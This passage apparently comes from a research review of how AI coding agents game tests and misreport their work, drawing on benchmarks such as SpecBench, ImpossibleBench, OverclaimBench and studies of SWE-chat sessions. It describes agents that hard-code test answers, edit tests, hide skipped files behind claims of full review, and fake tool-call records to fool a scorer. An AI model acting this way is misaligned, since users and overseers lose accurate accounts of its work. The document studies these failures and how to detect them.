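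The researchers detected mocks by searching for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names used in test code. This was accurate in 94 of 100 commits they checked, but it cannot show whether a mock was a bad choice, and they did not measure whether the agents' tests missed more faults. The study therefore does not establish that agents use too many mocks, only that they use more. Mocks are also a legitimate way to avoid flaky tests, because a test that never contacts the real email service cannot fail when that service is slow.

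## When do agents satisfy the tests without doing what was asked?

In test gaming, an agent makes the tests pass without doing what was requested. A test that uses a mock can also pass on faulty code even though the agent was trying to do what the user wanted.

In the library example, the agent has to raise the maximum fine from 500 cents to 800. The reminder test passes only if the reminder for a book 30 days overdue states a fine of 600 cents.

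- The agent makes an honest partial fix if it corrects the fine charged at the desk, leaves the reminder test failing and tells the user.
- It writes an overfitted fix if it removes the maximum from the reminder by mistake. Thirty days at 20 cents gives the expected 600, but a book 50 days overdue gives 1,000 instead of 800.
- It misreads the result if it takes the failing test for a passing one.
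- It games the test if it makes the reminder state 600 cents whenever a book is exactly 30 days overdue, and leaves the old maximum in place for every other book.

Both the overfitted code and the gamed code would fail a hidden test for 50 days, so failing it does not prove gaming. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to check the code, what the agent wrote while it worked, or whether the instructions ruled out what it did, and some cases remain unclear even then.

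### Why a loop that stops at a pass favours shortcuts

Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of producing a genuine fix and a 2% chance of producing a shortcut that passes the tests. If the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, 2 out of every 12 passes, or 17%, will be shortcuts. On a harder task, where the chance of a genuine fix is only 1%, two-thirds of the passes will be shortcuts, even though the chance of a shortcut on each attempt is still 2%. An agent that can stop and admit failure will end fewer runs with a shortcut.

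Keeping the best of several results has a similar effect. In the flight-delay experiment, the top scores came from runs that broke the data rules.

Training can make a model more inclined to take shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, a shortcut gets the same reward as a genuine fix. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which this kind of training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Rewarding something other than test results doesn't necessarily help. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back one training run partly because agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

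### A library that the tests never touched

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) had agents rebuild a data table, a web page component that displays rows and columns and lets users sort and select them. The agents had to rewrite the table from one framework, React, in another, Angular, as a library that developers could add to their own applications. They had the running original as their specification, and the researchers had 222 tests that compare the new table's behaviour with the original's. These tests operate the table in a browser, so they need a demo application that displays it.

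The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot CLI 18 times, three times with each of two models (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) under each of three conditions. In six runs, the agent had no access to the test suite. In the other twelve, it could run the suite and see the names of the tests that failed, but not their code. In half of these twelve, the researchers also warned the agent to treat the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal".

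Without the suite, the agents wrote genuine but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With it, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the suite, and its library passed 161.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether each demo used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and moving around the table with the keyboard. In 7 of the 12 runs with access to the suite, the library lacked at least one of these four functions or contained a version that the demo never called. The agent had written the behaviour directly into the demo instead. In one run, it had produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines. A developer who installed one of these libraries would find functions missing or rely on code that the 222 tests had never run.

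To confirm this, the researchers replaced library functions with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the tests must have been using the demo's own copy. The same change to a library that Claude's demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Across the seven runs, disabling the 12 unused functions the researchers found never changed the result. The tests check only what happens on the page, so they cannot show where the code is, just as behavioural tests cannot show that an agent has left a project unmigrated.

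Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. It still fits the definition of test gaming, since the user asked for a library and the agents passed the tests without delivering a complete, working one. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it was tailoring its code to the tests. The researchers consider both this explanation and the possibility that an agent did not understand that the demo was supposed to use the library.

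The six other runs are an imperfect comparison because those agents built no demo, so they had nowhere else to put the behaviour. The suite gave agents a target, but also a reason to build a second program where the code could end up. Four Claude runs scored 222 with all four functions in the library, so the suite did not make the failure inevitable. The study covered one task with three runs per combination, so it shows that current products can fail this way but not how often they do.

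Access to the suite also affected work that the tests did not measure. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without the suite, but none in the six runs with it.

### Features that work alone but not together

*SpecBench* measures the difference between passing the tests an agent can see and meeting the specification. It has 30 tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel, for which the reference programs range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The benchmark's main measure is:

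gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap reached 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The researchers also fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (28 in the abstract). This line describes the worst runs rather than the typical one, and program size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

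The clearest case of gaming came from an agent asked to write a C compiler. It produced a 2,900-line program that stored the expected outputs for the visible tests and looked them up instead of compiling anything. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. An outer search program selected the lookup program over the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

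Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but did not share the information they needed to work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden test results a "reward hacking gap", but they say that this agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. Most of what they measured is closer to overfitted or incomplete fixes than to deliberate exploits.

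Two further results support that reading. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The agents may have been unable to do some of this work. The researchers also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid C programs. Nobody had used the visible tests to develop it, so gaming them cannot explain the 14.5-point gap.

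Whether the agent took a shortcut or was unable to design the database makes little practical difference to someone who receives it, since the queries fail either way. The distinction matters more to whoever has to prevent the next failure, because telling an agent not to take shortcuts will not help it design a database.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the specification or each other. For example, the specification might imply that a function should return 2, while the altered test expects 3. The agent is told that the specification takes priority and that it must not modify the tests. Because a correct program fails the altered tests, the pass rate measures how often agents violate these instructions, and there is no need to infer what they were trying to do.

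GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks made from SWE-bench by changing one expected value in the tests, but only 2.9% of similar tasks made from LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithmic problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that handled the tested input as a special case. Hiding the tests brought the rate of such workarounds close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

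The measure counts an agent as compliant if it tries to game a test and fails, so it can overstate how compliant weak models are. It also counts an agent as a violator if it changes a faulty test and openly tells the user, although some users might welcome the repair. Phan and colleagues raise this second objection and design their own benchmark to avoid obvious contradictions.

Two studies have applied the same idea to models from 2026. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a small preprint, tested three Claude models on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as recognising palindromes, in which one of five tests contradicts the specification. Seven models each made 120 attempts.

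| Model | Violations, Ghosh | Violations, Ozer and Nti |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 69% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 86% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | not tested | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 violated the specification in more than a fifth of Ghosh's tasks and in none of Ozer and Nti's. The two studies used different tasks and instructions, and a contradiction may be easier to notice in a palindrome checker than in an algorithmic problem. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's violation rate in one setting will carry over to another.

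Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the results, reports reward-hacking rates of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With an instruction against reward hacking, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

*CheatBench* tests agents on tasks that look possible and in which the user clearly expects independent work. In its software engineering tasks, an agent commits a violation if it seeks out the existing fix instead of writing one. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol did this in none of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 10% and Kimi K3 in 53%. But across all ten categories, most of them unrelated to coding, GPT-6 Astra's violation rate was 47% and GPT-6 Sol's was 72%. The researchers warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

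### Three time horizons for one model

Gaming also affects estimates of what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, for instance, the model had obtained information about the hidden tests.

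| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A model's success rate depends on how gamed attempts are scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three as asked, fails three and passes the tests on the other four without doing what was asked. Its success rate is 30% if those four count as failures, 50% if they are left out (three of six) and 70% if they count as successes. A time horizon can change even more than a success rate, as METR's comparison of tests and maintainers showed.

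Counting cheating attempts as failures correctly measures how often users get what they asked for, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining attempts are representative. They weren't in this case, because the exclusions left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

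METR's standard method gives 11.3 hours, which is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. The 270-hour figure is therefore poor evidence that the model can do nearly seven working weeks of software development on its own.

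This also affects ordinary benchmark scores. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own models, found that Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0% in a stricter harness. Cursor no longer treats the standard SWE-bench Pro score of its own model, Composer 2.5, as reliable, because that score partly reflected access to known fixes.

### How much do ambiguous instructions explain?

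An agent given contradictory instructions has to break one of them. Ozer and Nti told their agents to follow the specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They did not say which took priority. A human developer might reasonably follow the tests, since they decide whether the client accepts the work, and a written specification can be out of date.

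A follow-up experiment supports this view. The agents received an added instruction to give the specification priority, leave any test that contradicted it failing, and explain the conflict. All seven models made 40 attempts each, and none of the 280 attempts broke the specification. In the matching attempts without the instruction, the five models that had violated the specification did so 88% of the time. The earlier violations were therefore not due to an inability to comply.

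Wording had a large effect in other experiments too. On one set of tasks in ImpossibleBench, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's violation rate from 92% to 1%. In a chess task, violations fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask the agent to show its ability against other players rather than beat the best chess algorithms. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can influence the rates it observes.

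But besides settling an ambiguity, Ozer and Nti's added instruction described the exact situation the agent would face, told it what to do and said that reporting the conflict was acceptable. Agents that obey such an instruction may still have known, without it, that they were not doing what the user wanted. Two language models examined the records and judged that the agent recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning in 97% of the violations, and described its own approach as a hack, hard-coding or cheating in 34%.

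An agent that recognises a conflict between the tests and the request can still be acting in good faith if it tells the user how it resolved the conflict. Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 violations, which looks like a debatable choice made openly. Gemini 3.6 Flash explained it clearly in none of its 120 violations. An agent that believed the tests took priority would have had no obvious reason to omit the explanation.

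Clear instructions worked less well on larger tasks. On ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's violation rate only from 66% to 54%. In the data-table experiment, every agent was told to deliver reusable parts instead of one large demo, but most of those that ran the tests still left part of the library missing or unused. Ambiguity is an even weaker explanation for the compiler that stored its answers, because no reasonable reading of a request for a compiler would allow stored answers.

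Ambiguity therefore probably explains much of the violation rate on tasks with contradictory tests, but much less of the gaming on tasks that an agent could have completed honestly. Saying which instruction takes priority takes almost no effort, but it helps only with conflicts that the user foresees. In other conflicts, the result depends on the model's default behavior. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's study received the same ambiguous instructions as the other models, and they reported the contradictory test to the user in 238 of 240 attempts.

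## How often do agents claim success that their records do not support?

Gaming a test does less harm when the agent tells the user about it, as Kimi K3 did in most of its violations. But a user who reads only the agent's closing report depends on it being accurate. A closing report is unfaithful if it contains a claim that the agent's own records contradict or do not support.

If the library agent's last test run printed "1 failed, 40 passed" and the agent reports that all 41 tests pass, its claim is false. If all 41 did pass, but the agent then edited `reminder` without rerunning them, the claim is unsupported, although it may be true. Either claim is a lie only if the agent believed it was false and wanted the user to accept it. Researchers can often tell from the records whether a claim is false or unsupported, but seldom what the agent believed, so most count unfaithful claims without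 deciding which are lies.

An agent can complete the work and still report it falsely. In case r4162 from Yang and colleagues, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that pending items had risen from 6 to 14. All four files existed, but the total was 10.

### 435 reports from real sessions

To estimate how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat and looked for one complete report in each. They found no suitable report in 33 sessions, excluded 16 reports as outside the study's scope, and could not settle whether another 16 belonged in it, which left 435 reports.

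One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another checked the result. They accepted a claim only if the records supported it as stated, for the conditions and code version it described. They marked a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if they could identify something in it that went beyond the records. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They left a claim unresolved if the relevant evidence was missing.

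Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, with a sampling margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Among those 162 reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

The true share in this sample may be higher, because an unresolved claim did not count against the agent. The sample may also be unrepresentative. The developers in it chose to log their sessions and worked in public repositories, and sessions whose results they abandoned may have left no logs.

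### What agents get wrong about their work

Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases to examine the kinds of claim involved. They started from 1,221 instances of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang and colleagues (2026) had labelled in real sessions for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. After checking the records, they could classify 339 claims.

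| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent said "All changes are in place" after updating one form, but the page's separate controls still worked the old way. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed a missing message on a mode in which the program does print that message. |
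| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said its fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed. |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.)

Agents flatly misreported a check in only 21 of the 339 claims, or 6.2%. These include checks other than tests, such as the Biome run that an agent called "All clean". More often, the agent had done real work but claimed too much for it. In 56 claims, it treated an edit or a genuine check as proof of some further effect. In 71, it promised behaviour under conditions that the code did not handle. For instance, one agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious finding. But the search page explicitly requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied.

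Comparing reports with test logs would therefore catch few of these claims. But the shares cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users soon notice a broken feature, whereas they may never learn that a test failed if the software seems fine. Misreported tests could be more common among claims that nobody challenged.

### A repair that created no tables

A user's program reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was meant to create them, and assured the user that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent reread the routine and found that it had created no tables, because it discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did.

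The agent did add the calls, and a report saying only that would have been true. It inferred the rest of what it reported. It could have checked by listing the tables or restarting the server, but it left that to the user.

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the challenge in 286 cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns, 35 tool calls and 12.7 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and under six minutes, but one in ten cases took more than half an hour. These times cover only periods when the agent was responding or running tools, not the time users spent reading and thinking. They also include work that would have been needed even if the agent had reported honestly, such as repairing the database routine.

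Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The unfaithful reports may not fully explain the difference, since software that still doesn't work is annoying even when the agent describes it accurately.

### Checking the claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a tool that uses a language model to look for unfaithful claims. It takes the report and the records that preceded it, picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the records, using the four categories to guide what it looks for. It then returns a verdict on each claim with supporting evidence. The researchers compared it with GPT-6 Astra, which could search the same records but was given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

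Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that are flagged. The comparison covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published percentages imply that 484 of these claims were unfaithful, which gives the counts in the last three columns.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
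| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Baseline | 78.8% | 59.7% | 289 | 195 | 78 |

In one report, the agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, which the baseline missed. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation had created a file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, though the installation normally creates it.

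The baseline may have detected some errors but left them out as too minor to report, and any unfaithful claim it didn't mention counted as a miss. The comparison also doesn't show whether the categories or some other part of the procedure caused the difference in results. The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look better than it is.

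FaithDetector's precision would fall if agents made unfaithful claims less often. It flagged 87% of unfaithful claims and 2.2% of faithful ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 claims were unfaithful, it would flag about 43 of them and about 21 faithful ones, so its precision would be 67% instead of 91%.

### Reviews of files that nobody opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes OverclaimBench, whose tasks leave little doubt about what the agent did, so its report is easier to check. The agent must review a collection of files and say how it scoped the review. Three of the five scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a check of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two involve planning work from a software team's backlog and vetting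 mathematical proofs. In every scenario, the files fit within each model's context window.

Twelve agents each attempted every scenario 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent or any of its subagents had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%).

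Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of unopened files. In 409 of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 213, it didn't mention that it had left files unopened. Smyth and colleagues call all 622 of these reviews misleading, which is 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

| Agent's model | Runs with every file opened | Incomplete reviews: claimed complete | Incomplete reviews: gap not mentioned | Incomplete reviews: gap disclosed |
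|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| All twelve | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok 4.6 usually did not mention the files it had skipped, and it disclosed gaps no more often than Fable 5, although it looks by far the most truthful if only explicit claims are counted.

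The researchers planted between one and four defects in each scenario. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had opened every file, though differences in difficulty between scenarios may account for part of that ratio. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim therefore doesn't cause the misses, but it removes the user's reason to check the code again.

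These rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers made the scenarios large and spread the evidence over several files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made them harder for Anthropic's models.

### Are false reports becoming more common?

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its actions. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of these episodes.

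From February 2025 to April 2026, the share of episodes that were false reports rose, while the total number of episodes per user turn fell. False reports could therefore have become rarer per turn even as their share grew. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 turns and the share of false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 turns.

The increase in the share is also uncertain. Developers moved from code-editor agents towards command-line agents during this period, so a difference between the two types could have changed the overall share. When Tang and colleagues analysed each type separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

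Inaccurate self-reports and faulty code occurred together about 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. This association is weak and may be partly an artefact, because faulty code gives a developer a reason to question the report.

### Comparing the claim with the outcome

Some researchers compare an agent's claim with the result of the task rather than with the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues describe a workshop study by Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, that did this on two benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld. Advani compared the agent's closing statement, or the status it had entered, with the output of a program that checks whether the task succeeded. Agents' claims of completion often did not match the state of the test environment. This method can detect agents that claim success after failing, but not false statements about tasks that succeeded, such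 as a wrong count of to-do items.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) found over-claims in only 11 of 504 steps. The study gave four coding agents three-step tasks in small repositories, with and without a page of project rules. It counted an over-claim when the agent's final message said the task was complete but fewer than half of the study's hidden tests passed.

All 11 over-claims came from Codex working with the rules file, and they had an unusual cause. One rule required certain requests to carry an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice for one payment. Codex applied the rule to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned. The hidden tests' requests had no key, so the program rejected them. The problem carried over into later steps, and the 11 cases came from only four repositories.

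In one of these messages, Codex correctly said that issuing an access key required an idempotency key and that all 17 tests passed. Only its claim of completion was doubtful, and that depended on how one read the rules. The rules also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Yang and colleagues might well have judged the message faithful. Dhuri points out that his label does not mean the agent misreported its own tests.

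His low rate also reflects how rarely the agents failed. Without the rules file, they passed 98.2% of the hidden tests by the last step, so they had few failures to misreport. With the file, Codex completed 36 steps. In 12 of them, fewer than half of the hidden tests passed, and Codex claimed completion in 11 of those 12.

### Why the rates range from 2% to 80%

Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own work (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). In about 2% of them, a language model judged that the agent had severely misrepresented its success. A severe rating required either blatant misconduct or serious consequences. The table compares the 2% figure with the others, some of which are calculated from published counts.

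| Study | What counts | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Gap denied or not mentioned | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Gap denied or not mentioned | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | An unfaithful claim | 2,356 claims | 20.5% |
| Dhuri | Completion claimed, under half of hidden tests passed | 209 completion claims | 5.3% |
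| Dhuri | Completion claimed, under half of hidden tests passed | 504 steps | 2.2% |
| Zhang | Severe misrepresentation of success | 8,600 sessions | about 2% |

The studies by Yang and Zhang both draw on SWE-chat, but one rate (37%) is nearly 20 times the other (2%). The higher rate counts any unfaithful report, even one that only gets the number of to-do items wrong, an error that would hardly qualify as severe and so be counted in the lower rate. The 37% is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to trust every sentence of a report, and the 2% is more relevant to one worried that a false report could hide a serious problem.

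The two figures from Smyth and colleagues also measure different things. The 80.4% is how often agents conceal a gap when they have left one, while the 54.6% also depends on how often they leave one. If agents opened every file more often, the second figure would fall even if they were no more honest when they skipped some.

The rate of unfaithfulness also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per report. The average report had about six checkable claims. If each had an independent 20.5% chance of being unfaithful, about 73% of reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim. The actual share was half that, because the unfaithful claims were concentrated in a minority of reports.

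### What the companies measure

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran on it. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 include a score for "false completion claims". In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it looked for in coding traffic. In the same card, OpenAI acknowledges instances of the model "fabricating research results", as quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

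Both companies therefore treat a false report as a separate problem from a failed task. Their results may still differ from OverclaimBench's. Coding traffic presumably includes many short tasks that the model completes, so a model could mislead users in most of its incomplete reviews but in only a small share of all its conversations.

Agents may have improved somewhat. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi concludes from Anthropic's card that Opus 4.8 was considerably more honest than its predecessor, especially when working as an agent. The later Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports in OverclaimBench, though that was still 59%.

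### Lost information, habit, training or intent

An agent may make a false claim because it lacks the facts. Piping test output or condensing the conversation can remove a test failure from what the agent sees. When work is delegated, the main agent may see only a subagent's summary of it. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in 1,200 further runs with six models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest. Agents were more likely to open every file when they used subagents. But when the Claude models still left a review incomplete, they were more likely to mislead the user about it, as one would expect if information was lost in the subagents' summaries. The GPT models misled the user in nearly all their incomplete reviews under both conditions. An agent working alone had no summaries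 to rely on, and the whole collection fitted in its context window, so lost information can't explain most of these misleading reports.

Another possibility is that models habitually end with a confident summary, whatever they did. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If agents had only lost track of a file or two, those that skipped almost everything should have made the claim much less often. More capable models from the same company were also no more likely to disclose a gap. These findings support this explanation but don't show how the models acquired the habit.

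Training could produce such a habit. If a grader sees only the final message, a false claim of success can earn the same reward as real success, and admitting failure may earn less. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims that its earlier model o3 made about its own actions. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a model trained to simulate an environment learned to insert assurances of success into its output. Its scores from a judging model rose, but its predictions were no more accurate. Graders are not always fooled, though. In another experiment Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive answers that ignored the question won less than 1% of comparisons.

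Training could lead to false claims even if the grader is never fooled. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it. False claims would then appear only on longer or more tedious tasks. This fits the finding that models did not reliably make false claims when given small collections of files, but Smyth and colleagues did not train any models to test this explanation or the one in which the grader is fooled.

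OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with tedious ones. Measuring its effect would require a version of GPT-5.6 trained without it.

Intent is the hardest explanation to establish. The best evidence is written reasoning that shows an agent knew something it left out of its report. In a case described by Zhang, an agent converting a set of tests noted in its reasoning that it had removed one that was failing. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted" and listed 16 conversions in the same file without mentioning the deletion. The agent clearly knew about the deletion when it wrote the report, but it may have considered it too minor to mention, since it also reasoned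 that most of the core functionality was intact.

The SWE-chat cases in which agents admitted their errors to users don't settle the question. In the database case, the agent found the fault only when it reread its code, which suggests carelessness. But Yang and colleagues selected these cases because the agent had admitted the error, so they exclude any agent that kept denying its error.

Some agents have falsified their records as well as their reports. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to read the transcripts and were testing ways to tamper with them. This is much stronger evidence of intent than an overconfident summary, though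 it comes from an unusual setting. Comparing a report with the agent's records therefore works only if the agent can't alter those records. Dhuri based every verdict on records out of the agents' reach.

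## Which checks make an agent's result more dependable?

A user who can't rely on an agent's report of its own work needs a check that the agent doesn't control. Any such check will still reject some good changes and accept some bad ones.

Suppose 60 of every 100 changes an agent makes are right, and a check accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 57 right changes and 8 wrong ones, so the share of accepted changes that are right is:

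57 / (57 + 8) ≈ 88%

Adding a second check with the same error rates raises the share of accepted changes that are correct from 88% to about 97% if the two checks err independently, because only 1.6 of the 40 wrong changes would pass both. If the second check makes exactly the same errors as the first, it accepts the same 65 changes and the share stays at 88%.

A checker can also make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose half of the 40 wrong changes come from misreading the request, and the checker misreads it in the same way. It accepts 19 of those 20 changes, the same rate as for right changes, and 4 of the other 20 wrong ones. Only 57 of the 80 accepted changes, or 71%, are then right. A checker that shared all of the agent's mistakes would leave the share of right changes at 60%, the same as with no check.

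An agent's own checks are the most likely to share its mistakes. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench. They rebuilt each agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment, ran the official tests on it and compared the result with that of the agent's own checks. The agents accepted 90% of the correct solutions but detected only 61% of the wrong ones. The published averages imply that roughly three in ten first solutions were correct, and that only 52% of those the agents accepted were correct.

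These checks were still useful. Success rates rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Luo and colleagues recorded the checks' verdicts on the first solution, where a pass multiplied the odds that the solution was right by about 2.3, compared with 1.1 for the final test results in FeatureArc. The tasks differ, but the gap fits the earlier explanation that agents keep working until their tests pass. The agents' main weakness was in repairing errors, as they fixed only 49% of those they had correctly detected.

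### A stop condition that runs the tests

In the basic agent loop, the work ends when the model decides it is finished. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a page of practical advice, describes a stop hook, a script that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and keeps the loop going until they pass. In the library program, the hook would get an exit status of 1 because the reminder still states the old fine, and the harness would return the failure to the model. A stop hook catches an agent that never ran the tests, missed a failure that a pipeline hid, or edited the code after its last test run.

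Checking only that a test command returns exit code zero misses faults that no test covers, and runs that return zero without doing the work. In the monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns that a test runner can return zero after finding no tests, and recommends also checking the number of tests and the contents of the results file.

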